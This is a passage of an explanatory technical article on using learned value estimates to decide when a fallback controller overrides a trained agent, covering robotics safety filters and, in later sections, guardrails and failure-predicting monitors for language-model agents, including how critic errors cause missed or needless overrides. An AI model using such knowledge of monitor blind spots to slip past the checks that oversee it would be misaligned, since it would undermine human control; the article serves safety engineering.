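# Learned value functions as the signal for overriding an agent's policy, and the effects of their errors

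## Values, critics and fallback policies

A learned value function is a trained estimate of how well an agent will do from its current situation onward. Some control systems let a trained agent act on its own until this estimate crosses a set threshold, then switch to a second, more cautious controller. Most work on this kind of switching comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward.

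A trained agent often performs better than any controller that engineers can verify, and switching lets them use the agent while keeping a verified, or at least simpler, controller as a fallback for situations the agent handles badly. This arrangement depends heavily on the value estimate. If the estimate is too optimistic, the agent stays in control and has an accident that the fallback would have avoided, and if it is too pessimistic, the fallback keeps interrupting an agent that was performing well.

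### States, policies and returns

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its position and speed and those of the traffic around it. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ (a number that scores the step) and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they use costs, where lower is better, instead of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

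The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also favours rewards that come soon. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives a rough horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds. A collision five seconds ahead then enters the return at roughly 8 percent of its full weight, which matters if the return is used to warn of collisions.

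### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The return of a single run depends partly on luck, and a value function averages the luck out. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

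which measures how much better or worse the action is than what $\pi$ would do on average in that state.

The superscript matters because a state's value depends on which policy acts from then on. A robot at the edge of a busy road is safe under a policy that waits but in danger under one that drives on, so the same state has a different value under each. An estimate fitted to one policy's behaviour therefore may not hold for another's.

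Since the return from now equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step, values in neighbouring states constrain one another:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s \,\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a self-consistency condition. $Q^\pi$ obeys an equation of the same form, with $Q^\pi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$ on the right-hand side, averaged over next actions drawn from $\pi$. Replacing that average with a maximum over next actions gives the value under the best possible policy.

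With a handful of states and known transition probabilities, one can solve these equations outright. A robot with a camera offers neither, so researchers train a neural network, the critic, to approximate the value function from experience. They could let each run finish and fit the critic to the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, does not wait that long. After a single step it compares the critic's current estimate $\hat V(s_t)$ with a target made of the reward just received and the critic's own estimate for the next state. The gap is the temporal-difference error,

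$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

and the update moves $\hat V(s_t)$ a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, calls this bootstrapping: the method updates estimates partly from other learned estimates, before the outcome is in.

The critic can update its estimate for a state after a single step, but an error in its estimate for the next state can carry over. Suppose the critic's estimate is 5 for the current state and 6 for the next, the step earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate for the current state rises from 5 to 5.14. If the next state is really worth only 2, the correct target was 2.8, and the estimate should have fallen. More experience from the next state onward would lower that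 state's estimate, and later updates would then correct the estimate for the current state. Whether this happens in practice depends on the training data and the learning method.

### The parts of a switched system

A switched system has a base policy, a fallback policy and a switch. The base policy is the agent's own and acts by default. The fallback policy, also called a backup, recovery, teacher or safe policy, can replace it. The switch uses the state, and often the base policy's proposed action, to determine which policy's action the system executes. Replacing the base policy's action with the fallback's is an override. The fallback need not be good at the task. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the fallback bring the system to its goal region with a known minimum probability, and suggests using a conventional feedback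 controller.

The switch needs an estimate of the future because a failure usually becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at speed. Accelerating breaks no rule at that instant, but it can lead to a crash that no later braking will prevent. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, distinguish safe states from "irrecoverable" ones. A car doing 80 km/h is in a safe state a kilometre from the kerb but in an irrecoverable state one metre from it, even though it has not hit anything yet. An alarm that first sounds in an irrecoverable state is accurate but too late to prevent the failure.

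### Simplex: a switch derived from a model

Long before deep learning, engineers built systems like this, under the name Simplex, to manage the risks of software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a process improvement already proven in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars. The standard remedy, running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote, didn't help, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote discards the improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes the system down.

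Simplex pairs a new, complex controller with a simple one that engineers already trust, and puts a decision module between them. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep balanced. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and control did not degrade. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

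The decision module needs the set of states from which the simple controller can still rescue the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definition: a set of states is recoverable if, from any state in it, the simple controller keeps the system inside the set without ever breaking a safety limit. For the pendulum, engineers worked this set out from physics. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes how they used properties such as the cart's mass and the track's friction in a Lyapunov calculation. A Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy, assigns each state a number that keeps falling while the simple controller acts. In the common form $x^\top P x$, where $x$ is the deviation from the target and $P$ is a fixed matrix, all states below a given level form an ellipsoid that the system cannot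 leave under the simple controller. The pendulum had two such ellipsoids, one inside the other, and the complex controller acted only within the inner one so that the simple controller always had room to recover.

Once the envelopes were known, the rule for switching to the safe controller was trivial. The system also needs a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the safe controller keeps control until it has stabilised the robot. Crenshaw notes that a faulty sensor could still have toppled the pendulum, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle.

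### What changes when a critic supplies the condition

In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Network Estimates of Stability Regions* (1998), Ferreira and Krogh replaced the Lyapunov functions with neural networks. Their test system was a small vessel that rises and sinks in a water tank as a piston changes the size of its air bubble. For each controller, they trained one network to classify states as inside or outside the region that the controller can stabilise, and another to estimate the future cost. The second network is a critic in the sense used here, because its training target included its own estimate for the next state. At each step, the system used the controller with the lowest estimated cost among those whose region contained the current state, with a rule against switching back too soon.

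This works without an exact model of the dynamics and without a Lyapunov function, which nobody can find for many systems. Ferreira and Krogh also found the learned regions much less conservative than those from most other methods. They prove that switching brings the system to its target if the costs are exact and the discounting is weak enough. If the costs are off by up to $\varepsilon$, they prove only that the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the errors. In the discounted case, engineers could not compute that neighbourhood even if they knew $\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that every learned region lies inside the true one, which is a large assumption because it is exactly what an engineer would want to check.

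Model-based switches are still used, and they also make errors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use one to guard a mobile robot whose main controller was trained by imitation. They note that overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the switch act too early. By construction, a certified region errs only toward switching too early, as long as the model and its assumed disturbances cover the real system's behavior. A critic has no such guarantee. Its estimate can be too high in one state and too low in the next, and the direction of the error can't be determined from the estimate alone.

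### Reward, risk and margin

The term "critic" describes how a network is trained but does not specify what it estimates. Switches in the literature use quantities with conflicting sign conventions, so a single convention is useful here.

| Quantity | What it measures | Direction | Override when the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Average discounted reward to come | Higher is better | Too low |
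| Risk estimate | Probability of a future failure, from 0 to 1 | Higher is worse | Too high |
| Safety margin | Closest approach to failure if the system acts as safely as it can | Higher is better; below zero means failure | Too low |

An ordinary critic estimates expected return, and Bolychev and colleagues use the base policy's own critic for this estimate. Expected return mixes safety with everything else in the reward, such as speed or energy use.

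A safety critic estimates only the risk of failure. Sue and colleagues describe two earlier systems, SQRL and Recovery RL, whose critics predict the probability of failure. This probability is a value function. If the reward is 1 at failure and 0 otherwise, the run ends at failure, and nothing is discounted, then the expected return equals the probability of ever failing. With a discount factor below 1, the expected return is lower than that probability and is no longer strictly a probability.

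A safety margin depends only on the worst future moment, unlike a return, which sums over all of them. If $\ell(s)$ is the distance to failure in state $s$, negative after failure, the margin is the smallest $\ell$ the system will reach under the safest available behaviour. Sha and colleagues used the term earlier for a plain distance, such as the shortest path to the edge of a cliff, but the later definition also accounts for motion. A robot two metres from the road that needs one and a half metres to stop has a margin of half a metre. If it needs three metres, the margin is already negative, although the robot is still on the pavement.

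### Missed and needless overrides

A switching rule can fail in two ways. A missed override leaves the base policy in control when the fallback would have prevented a failure or a serious loss. A needless override hands control to the fallback when the base policy would have done at least as well. Both definitions compare the two policies from the same state, so a dangerous state does not by itself justify an override. If the fallback would also crash, leaving the base policy in control is not a missed override.

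In an invented example, a delivery robot nears a crossing as a van approaches, and its base policy proposes to drive across. If the robot does so and the base policy stays in control, the true probability of a collision is 0.30, but the safety critic's estimate is only 0.08. Control passes to the fallback when the estimate reaches the switching threshold of 0.10. The fallback would stop the robot at the kerb and wait, which would remove nearly all of the danger. Because the estimate is below the threshold, the fallback doesn't take over and the robot drives into the road.

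That is a missed override, but the records may never show it, because the robot crosses unharmed seven times in ten and the log then looks like a success. Needless overrides are hard to detect because stopping the robot prevents the crossing that would have shown the override was unnecessary. If the road is empty, the true risk is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.15, the robot stops and the parcel is late, but nobody observes the safe crossing that would have followed.

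The accuracy of the estimate does not by itself determine whether the switch hands over control or whether the fallback can prevent harm. If the critic had put the van's risk at 0.20, the estimate would still have been a third too low, but the robot would have stopped. If the estimate had been exactly right but had arrived when the robot was already in the van's path, the switch would have handed over control as soon as its rule required, but stopping would have left the robot in front of the van.

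## Rules that turn a value estimate into an override

A switching rule combines an estimate, a threshold and an action to take when the estimate crosses the threshold. Most published rules use one of three estimates: the probability of a future failure, the safety margin, or the reward lost by letting the base policy act. Each estimate needs its own training target, and that target largely determines the errors the switch will make.

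### Limits on the estimated risk

SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning) and Recovery RL, both from 2020, set a limit on the safety critic's risk estimate. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, set out the shared method. Let $C(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let a failure end the run. The critic estimates

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, C(s_{t+k})\right],$$

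the discounted probability that the system fails after taking action $a_t$ and then following policy $\pi$. For each recorded step, the training target is

$$y_t = C(s_t) + \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,(1 - C(s_t))\;\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

The critic's training target is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it is the critic's own risk estimate for the next step, slightly reduced. Training therefore spreads high risk estimates backwards from recorded failures to the states and actions that led to them. Engineers only have to label failures and don't need a model of the dynamics or a measure of distance to danger.

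At run time, the base policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. Recovery RL executes the action if the estimate is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a limit between 0 and 1 that the user sets, and otherwise executes the fallback's action. SQRL has no separate fallback. According to Sue and colleagues, it trains the critic in advance and then uses it to constrain the agent's policy while that policy learns a new task. Recovery RL added the fallback and trained it to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. Because Recovery RL uses the critic both to trigger overrides and to train the fallback, an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe may not be overridden, and the fallback may also learn to choose it.

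Because of the discounting, the risk value depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.95 and the limit is 0.3. A crash that is certain to happen in 23 steps has a risk value of $0.95^{23} \approx 0.31$, just enough for an override. A crash with a probability of 0.32 at the very next step has nearly the same value. Lowering the discount factor without changing the limit delays the override for the certain crash.

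A critic of this kind also needs many examples of failure, which the system is meant to prevent. Luo and colleagues' method, MESA, takes the examples from logs of other environments with different dynamics, such as logs recorded before a robot's motors lost power. It trains the critic to adapt quickly, then adjusts it with a dataset from the new environment that is 10 to 100 times smaller. In simulation, this cut the number of failures during learning by up to half. Because the logs consist largely of failures, the critic overestimates risk at first and does so less as the agent gathers experience. Luo and colleagues consider this desirable because the early errors are then mostly needless overrides.

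### The reachability target

A label of 0 or 1 does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Where engineers can measure the distance to failure, they can train the critic on that distance instead. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) does this for a simulated racing car. Its $\ell(s)$ is the smaller of the distances to the track edge and to the nearest opponent, and it turns negative once the car leaves the track or hits another car.

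With deterministic dynamics, the safety margin obeys

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The closest approach to failure is either the present distance or some later one, and the maximum picks the action that keeps the later one as large as possible.

A critic can't learn reliably from this equation alone, because wrong functions also satisfy it. If $\ell$ never falls below −5, a critic that outputs −5 in every state satisfies the equation perfectly. Discounting removes the false solutions:

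$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

Each update with this target is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single function. The extra term can be read as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends now, in which case the margin is the present distance.

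Under this reading, discounting can also hide danger, because a run that ends early counts as one that survived. The discounted margin is therefore never lower than the true one. Suppose a robot is two metres from the road and the best margin it can achieve from the next step is −0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.02 - 0.495 = -0.475$, which is still clearly negative and so warns of the danger. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the target is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$, and the warning is lost. Every further step back from the danger raises the estimate again. Researchers therefore keep $\gamma$ close to 1; Oh and colleagues used 0.992.

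At run time, the switch compares the margin of the proposed action with a threshold $m$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{base}} & \text{if } \hat Q(s,a_{\text{base}}) > m,\\ \arg\max_{a'} \hat Q(s,a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fallback is the action with the largest margin as estimated by the same critic. If the values were exact, $m = 0$ would be enough, and the base policy would keep control until the last moment the fallback could still help. With a learned critic, a small overestimate near zero delays the override past that point, so engineers often set $m$ slightly above zero.

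Sue and colleagues do the same with an ordinary discounted return. Their reward grows with the distance from danger and includes a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They increase the penalty as the episode goes on, because discounting would otherwise shrink it and make safe and irrecoverable states harder to distinguish. In theory, the value is then positive in safe states and negative in irrecoverable ones. Because the learned critic is imperfect, they start with a threshold of zero and raise it by hand until the system stays safe.

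### A threshold set by hand on a running robot

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a switch of this type for a four-legged robot that runs among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Their values lie between −1 and 1, and values above zero mean danger, the reverse of the convention used here. The fallback takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05, which corresponds to a safety margin of +0.05, slightly before the nominal boundary. They chose this offset to compensate for learning errors without making the switch too cautious.

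The critic used by He and colleagues differs from the general recipe in two respects. It estimates what will happen if the base policy stays in control, rather than what the safest possible behaviour would achieve. It also counts a run as good only if the robot reaches its goal without a collision. Because a run that ends before the goal counts as a failure, discounting has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too cautious. They kept this effect very small with a discount factor of 0.999999.

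The critic is trained on 200,000 simulated episodes of the finished base policy. Because collisions are abrupt, the training labels are smoothed. The failure signal rises from −0.8 to 1 over the ten steps up to a collision, instead of jumping from −1 to 1. After an override, the robot searches the velocity commands that the critic rates as safe for the one that brings it closest to its goal. The fallback policy then makes the legs follow that command.

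He et al. tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles packed more tightly than in most of its training. Each run ended in success, a collision or a timeout.

| Setting | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With the switch | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| With the switch, labels not smoothed | 81.7% | 14.7% | 3.6% | 2.27 m/s |

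The switch removed about three quarters of the collisions but hardly raised the success rate. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points and timeouts rose by 14, so the switch mainly replaced crashes with timeouts, which is an improvement for most purposes.

The exact value of the hand-set threshold had little effect on safety in this system. When He and colleagues varied it from −0.001 to −0.1, the collision rate stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 percent, and the differences were no larger than those between training runs. The training target had a far larger effect, as removing the smoothing from the labels raised the collision rate to 14.7 percent.

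On the physical robot, the switched system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. In a dim corridor, it collided once with an object that the vision network had failed to detect. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the critic's input showed a clear path. The critic also learned only from static obstacles, and He and colleagues warn that an object moving faster than the fallback can run may hit the robot.

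### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A switch that replaces the whole action can cause a sudden jolt, which is a particular problem if the base policy is a human driver. A smoother alternative from control engineering is the control barrier function, a function $h$ that is at least zero throughout a safe region, together with a limit on how quickly $h$ may fall from one step to the next. The limit tightens as the system approaches the edge of the region.

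Applying the limit normally requires a model that predicts the next state. Oh and colleagues avoid this by using the learned safety margin as the barrier function, since $Q(s,a)$ already describes what follows from an action. They call the result a Q-CBF. At each step, their filter solves

$$\min_a \ \lVert a - a_{\text{human}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a) \ge \kappa V(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant from 0 up to but not including 1. (Oh and colleagues write it as $\gamma$, which here stands for the discount factor.) The filter executes the action closest to the driver's own that does not use up the margin too quickly. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and a margin of 10, an action may reduce the margin to 9. With a margin of 1, it may reduce it only to 0.9. As long as the margin is not negative, some action always qualifies, because the safest one has $Q(s,a) = V(s)$.

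Oh and colleagues compared this filter with a hard switch in a study of 83 people driving in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. Both used the same critic, so only the rule differed. The smooth filter intervened during more of the driving time (30.3 percent against 19.7 percent), but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers with the smooth filter reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the hard switch. They also had significantly fewer failures than unassisted drivers, but the difference in failures between the two filters was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the smooth filter improves on the hard switch in comfort and control than in safety.

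The two rules also respond differently to errors in the critic. An error affects a hard switch only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. The smooth filter uses the ratio of $Q$ to $V$ at every step, so an error in either can alter the driver's input even when the car is well within the safe region, but it usually causes a small correction instead of a full takeover. Oh and colleagues note that any safety guarantee depends on the learned function being a valid barrier, and they did not set out to prove that it is.

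### From important states to the value gap

A rule can also compare how much reward different actions lead to. An early version comes from work on teaching, in which a trained agent, the teacher, advises a student that is still learning. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, introduced importance advising, which gives advice in states where the choice of action makes a large difference:

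$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the teacher's own value function. If $I(s)$ exceeds a threshold, the teacher steps in.

This formula leaves out what the student is about to do. Suppose the delivery robot waits at a kerb as a van approaches, and the teacher's values are 8 for waiting and 2 for crossing. The range of 6 is large, so the teacher takes over even if the student was going to wait and no override was needed.

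Other methods override whenever the student's action differs from what the teacher would probably do. These methods take the student's choice into account, but they treat every difference as an error. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle, where the student wants to overtake and the cautious teacher would stay behind. A rule based on agreement gives the teacher control every time, so the car never overtakes, and the combined system can do little better than its teacher.

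Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, overrides only if the student's choice would cost too much by the teacher's own values. The teacher $\pi_t$ is the fallback policy and the student $\pi_s$ is the base policy. The teacher takes over when

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_s}\left[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the return if the teacher acts from now on. The second is the return if the student takes one step and the teacher acts afterwards. The gap is the expected return lost by letting the student take that step, which equals the student's expected advantage relative to the teacher with the sign reversed. At the kerb, suppose $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and the teacher's value is 8. If the student proposes to wait, the gap is 0 and the student keeps control. If it proposes to cross in front of the van, the gap is 6 and the teacher takes over. If the road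 is empty and crossing has a value of 7.5, the gap is 0.5 and the student may cross.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) applies a related advantage rule to a safety cost. Bolychev and colleagues' wrapper compares the critic's value with the best value reached so far in the run.

### What the value-gap bound promises

Xue and colleagues prove that the combined controller $\pi_b$, in which teacher and student take turns, cannot do much worse than the teacher alone. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of a run, then

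$$J(\pi_b) \ge J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much of the time the teacher is in control.

The proof starts from the standard result that the difference in return between two policies equals the discounted sum of advantages along the path that one of them follows. Here the path is the combined controller's, and the advantages are relative to the teacher. A step under the teacher contributes zero on average, and a step under the student loses at most $\varepsilon$, since otherwise the teacher would have taken over. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the student's steps account for a share $1-\beta$ of that total.

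This argument holds only if $\beta$ is the plain discounted share of steps under the teacher. Xue and colleagues instead define $\beta$ with more weight on steps where the two policies differ strongly, which can make the loss look smaller than the proof justifies. Their appendix restates the theorem without the factor $1-\beta$, and that weaker version holds under either definition.

The bound is also loose in the driving experiments. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a teacher that controls less than 5 percent of the steps, it permits a loss of at least 114, although the reward for reaching the destination is only 20. Each student step may add a small loss, and the bound allows for the case in which every step adds the maximum.

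The theorem assumes the teacher's exact values. The actual system estimates them by averaging ten networks trained on 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving, with noise added to the actions so that the data cover more states. If these networks underestimate the gap, the student keeps control at steps where the true gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the theorem does not limit how large that gap can be. Xue and colleagues partly address this by also handing control to the teacher when the ten networks disagree strongly.

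A good return does not imply safety either. For safety-critical tasks, they subtract $\eta$ times a safety cost $c$, such as a crash, from the reward. The total cost $C$ then satisfies

$$C(\pi_b) \le C(\pi_t) + \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

The last term means that the combined controller can crash more often than the teacher if it earns enough extra reward, for example by driving faster. A larger $\eta$ makes this trade-off less favourable but does not rule it out.

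### Driving with strong, medium and weak teachers

Xue and colleagues tested the rule in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. Their teachers were high-, medium- and low-performing snapshots of one agent, taken at different stages of its training. They compared the method with importance advising and with EGPO, which overrides when the student's action is unlikely under the teacher's policy.

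Students trained with Teacher-Student Shared Control reached similar performance within 200,000 steps, whichever of the three teachers they had. With the medium and weak teachers, the other two methods' students did much worse and stayed close to their teachers' level. The value-gap rule also led to lower safety costs during training than either alternative. Its override rate fell quickly once the student began to drive, while EGPO's remained high.

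The comparison is not entirely fair to importance advising, the older method. Steering and braking are continuous, so Xue and colleagues could not take the maximum and minimum value over every action. Instead, they sampled ten actions from the teacher's policy and measured the range of their estimated values. A competent teacher rarely proposes a disastrous action, so this range can be small in the states where a bad choice would be fatal.

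The experiments also measure how well a rule helps a student learn, which is different from how well it guards a finished agent. The student receives a penalty for steps that lead to an override, so the override rate falls partly because the student learns to avoid overrides. The advantage of the value-gap rule also depends on the task. EGPO did better on a simple pendulum, where the action is a single number and the teacher's choice is already close to the best one, but Xue and colleagues found that the value-gap rule did better on two simulated walking robots.

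### Recovery instead of refusal in language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. For an agent that acts in the world, blocking is also an action and can cause harm. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer leaves the car heading for it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the safety-margin rule to language-model agents. Its guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

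ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned with the discounted reachability target. It takes a text description of the situation and estimates the margin of each possible action. The margin depends on the outcome in the world, not on how the output is worded. For driving, $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road boundary, and for shopping it is the budget minus the total in the cart. If the margin of the agent's proposed action is zero or less, ReGuard substitutes its own action. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so it can protect different agents. Training it requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents still lack.

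In the shopping task, the agent has to bring a cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed cheap items first and ended at $118.98, while ReGuard ended at $40.94. Over eight starting carts, ReGuard succeeded in seven and the unguarded model in five. OpenAI's GPT-4o also succeeded in seven, with no special training. The task illustrates how the method works, but eight carts are too few to measure its success rate reliably.

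In a second task, the guardrail can only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. ReGuard raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, giving advice at 62.1 percent of the steps. With a driver that listened only to urgent warnings, success rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering action into ReGuard's prompt, so these results mainly measure how well it persuades a driver rather than how well it finds the right action. The fallback is also weaker than in the other systems, because the driver may ignore it.

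The strongest evidence comes from a task in which a language model steers a simulated car using text descriptions. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive alone to test its recovery policy. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a reference guardrail with access to the simulation's exact state. GPT-5, prompted to act as a guardrail with minimal reasoning, reached 39.5 percent, and the other prompted models did worse. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

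They then used the guardrails as switches around three Llama agents of different sizes. One baseline was a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety filter, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, an option a real car at speed does not have. Its success rate was no higher than the unguarded agents'.

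Pandya and colleagues also paired this classifier with a good fallback policy, which had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs on its own, but the success rate still did not improve substantially. The classifier predicted only one step ahead, so by the time it triggered an override, the car often could not recover. ReGuard did better with a fallback that was slightly weaker on its own, because its critic had learned to predict failures early enough for the fallback to act.

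ReGuard's critic agreed almost completely with the reference guardrail about whether a situation could still be saved, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.99. It rejected only 1 percent of the actions after which the best possible recovery would have kept the car safe, so it caused few needless overrides. However, it flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that the critic overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. Some of the remaining 44 percent may have come too late for any override to help, but the critic missed a useful override wherever the fallback could have saved the car by acting one step earlier.

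## What the value must tell the switch

ReGuard's critic accurately estimated the best possible recovery, but not the recovery that ReGuard's own fallback would achieve. More generally, an accurate critic can still cause the switch to make wrong decisions if the quantity it estimates does not determine whether an override would help.

### Level of risk and gap between policies

Whether an override helps depends on two probabilities: $p_{\text{base}}$, the probability of failure if the base policy stays in control, and $p_{\text{fallback}}$, the probability of failure if the fallback takes over now. The override lowers the risk by the gap between them,

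$$\Delta = p_{\text{base}} - p_{\text{fallback}}.$$

A limit on the estimated risk uses only the level of $p_{\text{base}}$. In two invented situations with a threshold of 0.10, such a rule makes the wrong decision both times, although every estimate is exact:

| Situation | Base policy fails | Fallback fails | Override lowers risk by | Rule's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot already sliding on ice into the road | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Override |
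| Robot about to cross a quiet road | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | No override |

On the ice, an override does not reduce the risk. At the quiet road, it would cut the risk to one eighth, but the estimate is below the threshold, so no override occurs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would protect the robot there, but it would also trigger overrides that don't help wherever both policies fail with probability 0.06.

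The level is a good substitute for the gap only if the fallback almost never fails, because the gap then nearly equals $p_{\text{base}}$. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that can stop on the pavement but not for one that is already sliding. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates "critical" states, where some actions stay within the risk limit and others exceed it, from "dangerous" states, where every action exceeds it. In a dangerous state, its safety mechanism permits only the least risky action. The choice of action may still matter a great deal there, but a high level of risk does not show whether it does.

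A gap rule needs a threshold too, because overrides take time. If a late parcel is a hundredth as bad as a collision, stopping the robot is worthwhile wherever the gap exceeds 0.01. Teacher-Student Shared Control compares values in this way, but its values estimate return.

### When a correct alarm does not help

The simplest fallback for a software agent is to run it again. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes a toy world in which half the issues are easy and half are hard, and an agent solves easy ones with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.1. Nine tenths of failures then occur on hard issues, so a predictor that recognises hard issues catches most failures, but a second attempt at those issues succeeds only one time in ten. The predictor misses the failures on easy issues, which are bad luck and which a second attempt would fix nine times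 in ten.

Shi and Assunção found much the same behavior in real predictors, which they trained on partial transcripts from seven language models that each attempted 500 real software issues. Using the transcripts did not measurably improve on predictions made from the issue's difficulty and the model's identity alone. An alarm based on such a predictor may correctly predict failure, but it gives little indication of whether a retry would avoid it.

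Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested overrides directly in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their critic, a small language model, estimated, while an agent worked, the probability that the agent would fail. When the estimate exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to its instructions. On held-out tasks, the critic rated a failing case as riskier than a successful one in about 94 percent of pairs. Yet with overrides on, one agent's success rate on a set of multi-step questions fell from 64 to 38 percent.

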